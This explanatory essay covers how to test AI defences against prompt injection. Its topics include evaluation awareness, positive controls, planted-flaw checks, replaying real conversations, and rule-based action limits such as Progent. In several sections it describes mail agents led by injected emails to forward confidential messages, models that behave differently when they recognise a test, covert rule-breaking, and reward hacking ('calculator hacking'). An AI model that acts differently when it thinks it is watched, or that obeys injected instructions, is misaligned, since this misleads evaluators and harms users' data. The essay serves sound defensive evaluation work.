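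The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the effect. Its results section says that the safety statements made the model comply more often, while its discussion says that the capabilities statements led to fewer refusals. The discussion fits the table above and the paper's title, so compliance and refusal may be swapped in the results section. Until someone clarifies this, the experiment is good evidence that the kind of statement matters but poor evidence about which kind makes the model safer. It also can't show how much awareness matters overall, because the reference statement mentioned a test too.

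### Why the causal studies disagree

Other experiments have addressed that broader question, with conflicting results. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenAI's reasoning models in situations where a model might secretly break a rule. It reports causal evidence that awareness of being evaluated reduces such behaviour and that lack of awareness increases it.

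*Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (Aranguri and Bloom, 2026) also found that mentioning a test makes open models appear safer than they are. On Kimi K2.5, Aranguri and Bloom compared continuations that started just before and just after the model mentioned a test. Zhuang and Aranguri explain that the sentence mentioning the test itself changed how often the model complied.

Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) added or removed such sentences in the reasoning of several open models and found little effect on behaviour, according to Jonnalagadda (2026).

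| Study | Models | Behaviour or change studied | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoen and colleagues | OpenAI reasoning models | Secret rule-breaking | Awareness reduced it |
| Aranguri and Bloom | Kimi K2.5 | Compliance before and after a mention of a test | The mention changed it |
| Knecht and colleagues | Open reasoning models | Adding or removing mentions of a test | Little change |
| Zhuang and Aranguri | Qwen3-32B | Adding different kinds of mention | Up to about 22 points between kinds |

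These results could all be correct. Models differ, and being watched matters more to a decision about secretly breaking a rule than to a decision about answering a plainly harmful question. A small average effect across different kinds of awareness could also hide larger effects from some of them.

Another explanation is that the model still recognises the test after the sentence mentioning it is deleted. Zhuang and Aranguri tried to repeat the Kimi experiment on Qwen3-32B by cutting the reasoning off just before the model mentioned a test. In 66% of continuations, the model soon mentioned the same kind of test again, because something in the request or the earlier reasoning had already prompted the idea. Removing the sentence from such a model's reasoning will have little effect even if recognition strongly affects its behaviour.

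Jonnalagadda studied the wording of the prompt instead, in an unreviewed draft covering more than 32,000 responses. A summary, *Eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, reports that the prompt's framing predicted changes in refusal more reliably than what the model said about being tested. This fits the idea that such remarks are often a symptom of the model recognising a test, though a prompt can also affect refusals for reasons unrelated to tests.

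Experiments by Nayan and colleagues show how easily other effects can be mistaken for evaluation awareness. They gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests with different introductions and had another language model judge the answers. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. Both introductions may simply have made the models more cautious, so the drop to 13.2% need not be an effect of evaluation awareness.

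The results also depended on the scoring. Scoring with an AI judge gave 21 significant effects among 140 combinations of model and introduction, while a simple search for refusal phrases gave one.

In a separate experiment on one small reasoning model, refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7% when the request described a hypothetical situation instead of a real one. Compliance barely changed, rising from 11.2% to 11.4%. Most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers, so a tester who counted every answer without a refusal as a successful attack would have greatly overstated the safety failure.

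Recognising a test probably changes the behaviour of some models, but there is no general way to correct an attack success rate for this. Testers have to measure the effect on the model and task in question.

### Realistic and test-like versions of one task

A tester can measure the effect of recognising a test most directly by preparing two versions of each attack that differ only in how much they look like a test. In the mail example, one inbox might belong to "Example Corp" and contain three neat messages, while the other has a plausible company name and years of clutter. The user's request, the attacker's email and the condition for success stay the same. The tester assigns the versions at random and compares the success rates.

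If an attack truly succeeds 10% of the time in the test-like version and 20% of the time in the realistic one, the tester needs about 200 independent trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 20 trials of each, the tester would usually miss it.

Clutter can also change the difficulty of the attack, because the agent may overlook an email in a full inbox. A tester can separate the two effects by varying clutter and signs of a test independently, much as the mixed prompt set separated format from purpose.

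If the two versions give the same result, being in a test may not affect the model's behaviour, or the model may have recognised both versions as tests. The tester can check by showing each version to a separate copy of the model and asking whether it looks like a test. Asking during the attack itself would reveal the test to the model.

Kaplan tried a less controlled version of this check while measuring how harmful training changed two small open models. The change was no smaller on the questions that looked most like tests. This is some reassurance about his results, but the questions also differed in other ways, and he doesn't rule out that looking like a test had an effect.

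### Removing the signs

A tester can also try to remove whatever gives the test away. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* studied agents in made-up workplace scenarios and found that their awareness of being tested depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was. An inbox full of convincing detail won't help much if the task makes no sense. Removing instructions that told the models to reflect on their own situation eliminated the awareness, even in capable models.

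AISI has built a tool that places a model in a simulation of a realistic deployment. This can make a test much more convincing, but the tester can remove only the signs of testing that someone has thought of.

Small changes in wording can also have unexpected effects. Nayan and colleagues found that neutral paraphrases of questions about whether a model was under its developer's oversight made 13 of 36 models significantly less accurate, and different models shifted in opposite directions. Stronger rewording could push a model's answers below chance while its internal calculations still distinguished tests from real use almost perfectly. So a rewrite that stops a model from correctly saying "this is a test" may not have removed the cues it recognises.

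### Replaying real use

A developer can build tests from real conversations instead of imitating them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. In these tests, the new models showed signs of evaluation awareness about as often as models in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests.

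The replays also predicted how the models would behave after release. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted whether it would go up or down in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Both percentages cover only the types of misbehaviour that the difficult prompts could test.

The replays were worse at predicting exact rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its training rewards it. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors arose because the simulated environment differed from the real one, for example in how tools behaved. On the main statistical measure, the replays did no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave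 as often as its predecessor.

Replay is much less useful for testing resistance to attacks, because few ordinary conversations contain them. Suppose a developer replays 100,000 conversations and finds no successful injection. If only 20 of them contained an injection, the result is consistent with a success rate of up to about 14% per attack. Adding attacks to the replayed conversations would keep the surroundings realistic, but the attacks themselves may look out of place.

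A replayed conversation also contains the older model's replies. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the last messages in real conversations with text from another model, the identity of the original model still affected how much the conversation looked like a test. Outsiders also rarely have access to private conversations, but Williams and colleagues found that a public collection of chats gave weaker but still informative predictions.

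### Changing what happens inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's parameters can try to suppress its recognition of tests directly, using a method called steering. They compare the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text, for test-like and real-looking prompts. They find the direction in which the two sets differ, then shift the activations towards the real-looking set while the model responds. If an attack then succeeds more often, recognising the test may have been protecting the model.

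It is hard to know what the direction represents. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found such a direction in six open models. It distinguished a set of test prompts from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. But the strength of this signal barely predicted whether a model would mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in most of the models it was about what a random direction would give.

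One interpretation is that the models often recognised tests without mentioning it, which is possible because at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness. Another is that the direction partly tracked something else, since the test prompts and the chats differed in subject and style as well as purpose. The format experiments show how misleading such differences can be.

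Even a direction that tracks recognition can affect other things. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for individual neurons, each of which produces one of these numbers, that were unusually active or inactive when a model mentioned a test. They held those neurons at their average level for other text. Holding 5,000 neurons fixed reduced the share of responses that mentioned a test to at most 1.4%, from between 12.6% and 51.8% depending on the model and benchmark.

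The model also refused fewer harmful requests, but this doesn't show that it had been refusing because it thought it was being tested. On Qwen's QwQ-32B, refusals also fell for requests where the model had never mentioned a test. Fixing 30,000 neurons lowered the refusal rate on these requests from 56.5% to 46.4%, while fixing the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered it only to 54.5%.

To find out why, Feng and colleagues repeated the intervention but preserved the part of the neurons' output that pointed in a direction known to produce refusals. The model still rarely mentioned tests, but about half of the lost refusals returned, so about half of the drop came from weakening refusal directly. The loss of statements about tests explained only 4% to 10% of the drop, and possibly none of it. The remaining 39% to 47% could reflect recognition of tests that the model hadn't mentioned,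 or other side effects.

Testers could therefore overestimate how often a real attacker would succeed. Suppose an attack succeeds 5% of the time in an ordinary test and 25% after steering. If the steering had similar side effects, perhaps 10 of the additional 20 percentage points would come from damage to the model's refusals, which a real attacker couldn't cause. Random interventions of the same size are a useful comparison, but they wouldn't reveal this problem because they don't specifically weaken refusal.

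### When the model mentions nothing

Many developers read a model's reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test. Frequent mentions of being tested can be enough to undermine the test. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of an Anthropic model because the model mentioned being tested so often. But a lack of such mentions doesn't show that the model failed to recognise the test.

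Researchers can study silent recognition by training a model to reveal it in another way. *Measuring non verbalised eval awareness by implanting eval* reports on models that Hua and colleagues had trained to believe they should add type hints (optional labels that state what kind of data a piece of code handles) when someone was evaluating them. The number of type hints measures recognition without relying on what the model says. These models normally mentioned nearly all of the recognition that the hints revealed, but when told to answer without reasoning first, they often added the hints without mentioning a test.

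Reading the reasoning would therefore have worked fairly well on these models in one setting and badly in the other. The researchers had given these models an unusual habit, so we can't infer how often an ordinary model stays silent. But testers should probably be particularly careful with models that answer without written reasoning, because there is little to read and a low count of mentions means very little.

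## Checks that show the test could have succeeded

A tester cannot anticipate every reason an attack might fail, but a positive control can catch many of them at once. A positive control is a run that must succeed if the test is sound. Medical laboratories do this when they test a sample known to contain a virus alongside patients' samples. If the known sample comes back negative, the patients' negative results cannot be trusted, even before anyone knows what went wrong.

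To build such a control for an AI defence, the tester weakens or replaces the defence until an attack should succeed, then runs the attack.

### Switching the defence off

The simplest control repeats the attacks without the defence and changes nothing else. With the mail agent, the tester disables the filter and sends the same emails to the same inbox. If the agent now forwards the confidential messages, the tester knows that it reads the emails, that it can carry out the attacker's task and that the scoring program can record a success. If the agent forwards nothing, a 0% attack success rate with the filter on is no evidence that the filter works.

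*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) applies this control to Progent, a defence that checks an agent's actions against a set of rules. In AgentDojo's office-work setting, no attack succeeded with Progent, but none succeeded without it either. Looking for the cause, the researchers found a log in which the agent opened a calendar entry containing the injection, ignored the injection and answered the user's question. They also asked the agent directly to carry out each of the attacker's six goals, and it could achieve three. They could therefore learn little from the other three about either the agent's resistance or the defence.

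Asking the agent directly to carry out the attacker's goal is a useful control because it separates an agent that won't do the task from one that can't.

An attack that works with the defence switched off may still be unable to get past a weak defence. A crudely worded email might work every time on an unprotected agent and never get through even a very poor filter. It would pass this control but have almost no chance of exposing a flawed filter.

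### Attacking a defence that others have broken

Carlini and colleagues warn that it is easy to design an attack that will not work on any model. They recommend trying a new attack on models already known to be insecure. Someone testing a mail filter could check whether the new attack gets past an older filter that other researchers have broken.

Beating the old filter shows that the attack can overcome at least some resistance, and it rules out many programming errors. But if a list of well-known attacks also gets through, this success is weak evidence that the attacker can adapt. Even an old filter that is hard to beat may have a weakness that the new one lacks. The control is most informative when the two filters work in similar ways and simple attacks fail against the old one.

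### Removing one part at a time

A defence often comes with other changes to the system. For example, a developer who adds a mail filter may also shorten long emails so that the filter can process them. The shortening might accidentally cut off the attacker's instruction. Carlini and colleagues advise removing the parts meant to provide security and attacking what remains. If the system still looks robust, one of the other changes is probably interfering with the attack.

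They suggest similar checks for adjustable defences and random ones. If a stricter threshold is supposed to make attacks harder, attacks should succeed at a very lenient one. If a defence relies on randomness, the tester can fix the random choice, confirm that the attack works, and then gradually bring the randomness back. An attack that fails even with the randomness fixed probably has an unrelated fault.

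Removing one part of a defence at a time can mislead when two parts do the same job. Suppose two filters block the same 95 of 100 attacks. With either one removed, the other still blocks all 95, so each looks useless. The tester has to remove both to see their effect. With four parts there are 16 combinations, and a tester who can't run them all should at least test each part alone and the full set without that part.

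### Planting a weakness that certainly exists

The controls so far don't show whether the attack could find a weakness in this particular defence. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) address this for image classifiers in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* by building a version of the defended model that is certain to have a weakness.

They start with an image $x_c$ and the allowance $\epsilon$, which limits how much an attacker may change it. They then create two sets of altered images. One contains $x_c$ and images with changes well inside the allowance. The other contains images at exactly the distance $\epsilon$ from $x_c$. Next, they keep every layer of the defended classifier except the last, which turns the classifier's internal numbers into a label. They train a new last layer $g$ to give the first set the label 0 and the second set the label 1. If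 $f^*$ stands for the layers they kept, the new classifier is

$$h(x)=g\big(f^*(x)\big)$$

with $h(x_c)=0$ and $h(x')=1$ for every image $x'$ in the second set. Each of those images is within the attacker's allowance and changes the label, so each is an adversarial example. The guarantee depends on the new layer labelling both sets perfectly. If training doesn't achieve this for an image, the researchers skip that image.

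They then run the original attack on $h$. Because $h$ contains almost all of the defended model's layers, anything in them that misdirects the attack's search should misdirect it here too. If the attack can't find an adversarial example for $h$, its failure on the original model gives little reason to believe that the original has none.

Defences that also reject suspicious images need two versions of the test, and an attack has to pass both. In the first, the researchers plant images that the detector accepts, so the attack has to fool the classifier without triggering the detector. But if the detector rarely rejects anything in the altered task, an attack that ignores it would still pass. In the second version, the attack therefore has to find images that the detector rejects.

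### Eleven of thirteen evaluations flagged

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences and required an attack to succeed on at least 95% of images. The original attacks on 11 of the defences did not reach that rate. Other researchers had already broken nine of these 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two.

One of the two defences had a reported accuracy of 60.15% under attack. Its original attack found an adversarial example in only 4% of the altered classifiers, although all of them contained at least one. The researchers discovered that some layers kept updating during the evaluation, so the classifier's behaviour changed while the attack was running. They froze those layers and increased the search from 20 steps to 75. The attack then passed the test on every altered classifier and reduced the defence's accuracy to 1% or less.

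The claimed figure for the other defence, which used a detector, was 99%. The original attack on this defence did not target the detector and scored 26% and 63% on the two versions of the test. A new attack on both the classifier and the detector scored 99% and cut the defence's accuracy to below 12%.

All 13 original evaluations were flawed, so the result shows that the test catches most flawed evaluations of this kind, but not what share of all published evaluations are flawed.

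The two flawed evaluations that passed did so for different reasons. In one, the attack worked, but the evaluation set it to move images away from the label the classifier predicted rather than from the true label. When the classifier was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test could not reveal this mistake because the altered classifier always labels the starting image correctly. In the other, the planted examples were too easy to find. A random search with about as many tries as the attack found an example more than 75% of the time, so a weak attack could also pass.

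The test therefore compares an attack with a random search. The researchers can also make the planted examples rarer. They compared three attacks that had reduced one defence's accuracy to 32%, 8% and under 1%. As the planted examples became harder to find, the two weaker attacks succeeded less often, while the strongest still succeeded every time.

A planted weakness can also be too hard to find. For four of the 13 defences, the improved attack failed the test even though it had drastically reduced the defence's measured robustness. Failing the test is a reason to distrust an attack's failures, but not its successes. Zimmermann and colleagues compare failing the test to finding a mistake in a mathematical proof, which means the proof no longer gives us a reason to believe the theorem, though the theorem may still be true.

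### Planted flaws in a mail filter

The method depends on replacing a classifier's last layer, so it can't be applied directly to a mail agent. Zimmermann and colleagues expect developers of other kinds of defence to design their own versions. A colleague of the testers could prepare copies of the mail agent's filter, each with one known gap, such as skipping attachments or ignoring the end of long emails. For each copy, the colleague confirms that an email using the gap gets past the filter, makes the agent act and is recorded as a success. The attackers then work on each copy without knowing where the gap is.

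The share of planted flaws that the attackers find estimates the attack's power, but the estimate may be too high. People can plant only the flaws they think of, and a developer who thought of a flaw would probably have fixed it in the real filter, so the flaws that remain are likely to be less obvious. Attackers who notice that one filter skips all attachments may not notice that another misreads a single unusual file format.

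### An invented example

In an invented example, a tester sends 100 attacks to a mail agent protected by a filter, and the scoring program records no successes. If the attempts are independent, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3% on the success rate per attempt.

After every tenth attack, the tester switches the filter off, sends a reference attack, and then restores the system so that the reference attack can't affect the next trial. The reference attack is an email that worked nine times out of ten on the unprotected agent before the test. It works after trials 10, 20, 30 and 40, then fails all six remaining times. If nothing had changed, the chance of six failures in a row would be one in a million.

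The tester discovers that the agent's account has lost permission to send mail to outside addresses. Without that permission, no attack could have succeeded, whatever the filter did. The fault could have begun at any point after the check that followed trial 40, so the last 60 trials are void. With 40 valid trials, the upper limit rises to about 7.5%.

The reference attack runs with the filter off, so it can't show whether the filter has become stricter during the test. To check for that, the tester would need an attack that works with the filter on, for example against a copy with a planted flaw.

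A colleague also prepares 30 copies of the filter with one planted flaw each. The attackers get 40 attempts at each copy, to match their 40 valid attempts at the real filter, and find 9 of the 30 flaws, or 30%. If we take 30% as the campaign's power, its failure against the real filter multiplies the odds that the filter is strong by $1/0.7$, or about 1.4. This raises a tester's confidence that the filter is strong from 50% to about 59%, or from 10% to about 14%.

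Thirty flaws are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval for the power runs from about 15% to 49%, so the first tester's final confidence could be between 54% and 66%.

The average can also hide a large difference between kinds of flaw. Suppose 10 of the planted flaws were obvious and 20 were subtle, and the attackers found eight of the obvious ones but only one of the subtle ones. The failed campaign would raise confidence from 50% to 83% if the real filter could have only obvious flaws, but to just 51% if it could have only subtle ones. Repairing the account and repeating the 60 void trials would bring the upper limit back to about 3%, but the attackers would probably still miss most subtle flaws, so trying a different kind of attack might help more.

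### What the report should state

A reader needs more than "0 of 100 attacks succeeded" to judge this test. The same invented test could be reported as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat model | An outsider who can send emails and knows how the filter works, but can't see the agent's replies |
| Attack budget | 100 emails, written by two people over three days |
| Controls | Reference attack worked 9 times in 10 at the start, with the filter off; attackers found 9 of 30 planted flaws |
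| Reset evidence | Messages and outgoing queue matched a saved copy before each trial; nobody checked the account's permissions |
| Test recognition | With the filter off, 20 realistic and 20 test-like trials showed no clear difference, but so few would usually miss one |
| Void trials | 41 to 100, because the account could no longer send mail outside |
| Result | No successes in 40 valid trials; upper limit about 7.5% per attempt |
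| Verdict | Inconclusive |

If the only possible verdicts were "weakness found" and "passed", this filter would have passed because the test was broken. Testers therefore need a third verdict, "inconclusive", and should decide before the test which control results would lead to it. If they decide afterwards, a developer could call any unwelcome result inconclusive, or keep void trials when they improve the score. A genuine successful attack proves a weakness even if every control has failed, so "inconclusive" should replace only a pass.

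Companies that handle payment-card data may need quarterly vulnerability scans of their internet-facing systems by an approved outside firm. A device that detects and blocks the scanner could make a vulnerable server look safe. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry (PCI) Approved Scanning Vendors Program Guide* (2010) therefore requires customers to configure such devices so that they don't interfere with the scan. The council also tests each firm's scanning system before approving the firm.

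Scanning companies do not treat a scan as clean if something interfered with it. Tenable's *PCI DSS Compliance* (2018) describes a warning given when connections that were open earlier have closed, and calls the resulting report "insufficient to certify this server". According to Detectify's *Scan Results & Compliance*, a scan fails if an active security system interfered with it, just as it does if it finds a serious vulnerability.

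For AI defences, separating the finding from the decision is clearer. "Inconclusive" describes what the tester learned, and a company can still refuse to release a product until it has a conclusive test. The card rule also needs to be adapted somewhat, because account bans and rate limits may be part of the defence. The tester can switch them off to see what the filter stops, then switch them on to see what a real attacker would face, and report both results.

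A joint test of AI agents by government bodies from several countries also allowed a third outcome. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that human reviewers could mark a run "NA" if, for example, a technical failure made it impossible to tell whether the agent would have behaved safely. The researchers excluded these runs when they calculated how often AI judges disagreed with the human reviewers. But they defined the pass rate as safe runs divided by all tasks, so an NA run lowers an agent's safety score. Void trials left in the total also lower an attack success rate, but that makes the defence look stronger, so the tester has to remove them.

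The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* proposes five principles that form a step-by-step plan for testing the safeguards that keep people from misusing a model. The institute's follow-up, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, presents an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Positive controls would fit well into such an argument, because attackers' failure supports a safeguard only if they would probably have succeeded against a weak one.

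### Passing a checklist is not enough

Carlini and colleagues compiled a long checklist for evaluating defences against adversarial examples. It begins with flaws that can invalidate a whole evaluation, such as a vague threat model, no adaptive attacks or no basic checks on whether the attacks work. It then lists mistakes that can hide a weak defence, such as using several nearly identical attacks or stopping a search too soon. The last items apply only to some defences and include removing components and attacking deliberately broken models.

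*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns that the items on its checklist are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation, and the first item is an instruction not to follow the list mindlessly. A completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item, while adversarial training, one of the strongest defences at the time, did not satisfy them all.

The list can't be complete, because each item is there only because it would have exposed a flaw in some earlier evaluation. A new kind of defence can fail in a way that no item covers. A developer who treats the list as a box-ticking exercise may also stop looking for the attack that would break their particular defence. Positive controls have the same limits, as with the two flawed evaluations that passed the planted-weakness test.

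Other people who repeat the evaluation can find mistakes that the original testers missed. Carlini and colleagues ask developers to release the code and the exact model they tested, with a simple way to run the whole defence on one input. Without these, outsiders can spend most of their time rebuilding the defence. When Athalye and colleagues examined the 2018 defences, they spent five times as long on rebuilding as on security tests. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-evaluated earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

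### Proofs and their limits

Some evidence for a defence doesn't depend on how good the attackers were. A mathematical proof can show that no alteration to a given image within the allowance $\epsilon$ will change a classifier's answer. If the proof is correct, that includes alterations made by attacks nobody has invented yet.

But such proofs usually cover only a specific set of images. Carlini and colleagues point out that a proof for the images in a test set doesn't apply to new images, which are the ones users care about. A proof for small changes to each pixel also doesn't cover larger changes or rotations.

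Proofs can also require a lot of computation. In 2019, checking even a modestly sized network was often impractical unless its designers had built it with proofs in mind. Many defences without proofs appeared far more robust, but the evidence for this was failed attacks. Zimmermann and colleagues reported in 2022 that defences with proofs were still less robust than adversarial training. For a mail agent, it is hard even to state what a proof should cover, because no simple measure of distance captures every email an attacker might write.

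### Fixed rules on what an agent may do

A developer can instead limit the agent's actions with a program outside the language model. Before the mail agent sends anything, the program might check that the recipient is in the user's address book. An injected instruction could still mislead the model, but the program would block any message to an unknown address. Anyone can read the rule and work out what it permits, so confidence in it depends less on how strong the test attacks were.

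This argument holds only if every action goes through the check, attackers cannot alter the check, and the program is small enough for someone to verify. The rules must also be right. In Progent, an ordinary program checks each action, but a language model writes the rules and may loosen them during a task after reading the results of the agent's actions. An attacker can therefore try to get that model to permit something harmful.

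Narisetty and colleagues tested this possibility. They ran a standard attack against an agent with and without Progent, then an adaptive attack that presented the harmful action as a routine, approved step. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, acted as the agent and also wrote the rules. The table shows the average attack success rate over three runs.

| Setting | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
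|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Workplace chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Including the office-work setting lowers every average but provides no evidence about Progent. Across the other two settings, the averages are about 39%, 6% and 4%, so the defence still blocks most of the standard attacks.

The adaptive result is harder to interpret. An attacker who knows about Progent can still use the standard attack, so should do at least as well as one who doesn't. Choosing the better attack in each setting would give an average success rate of about 4.8%, not 2.6%. The researchers suggest that the reassuring wording made the agent itself less likely to obey, and they acknowledge that the 2.6% may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence.

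A positive control could have helped to settle this, but the researchers didn't run the adaptive attack on the unprotected agent. If it had succeeded much less often than the standard attack there too, the attack's wording would have been at fault. The small differences between the three runs don't help, because a weak attack can fail just as consistently as a strong one.

The study is also small, with eight user tasks per setting. It has not been peer reviewed, and it comes from LaunchSafe, a company that builds its own security tools on fixed rules. Under the standard attack, the agent completed 45.2% of its users' tasks without Progent but 27.1% with it, and the defended runs needed about 15 times as many calls to the language model.

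Even if the rules worked perfectly, they wouldn't stop an attacker who reaches the goal through permitted actions, such as sending confidential material to someone in the user's address book. They also wouldn't prevent an injected email from making the agent write a misleading summary. And they are hard to apply when an outsider's email is supposed to affect what the agent does, as when a user asks it to add meeting requests to a calendar. One solution is to ask the user to approve each action, but people who see many approval requests may start accepting them without reading them.
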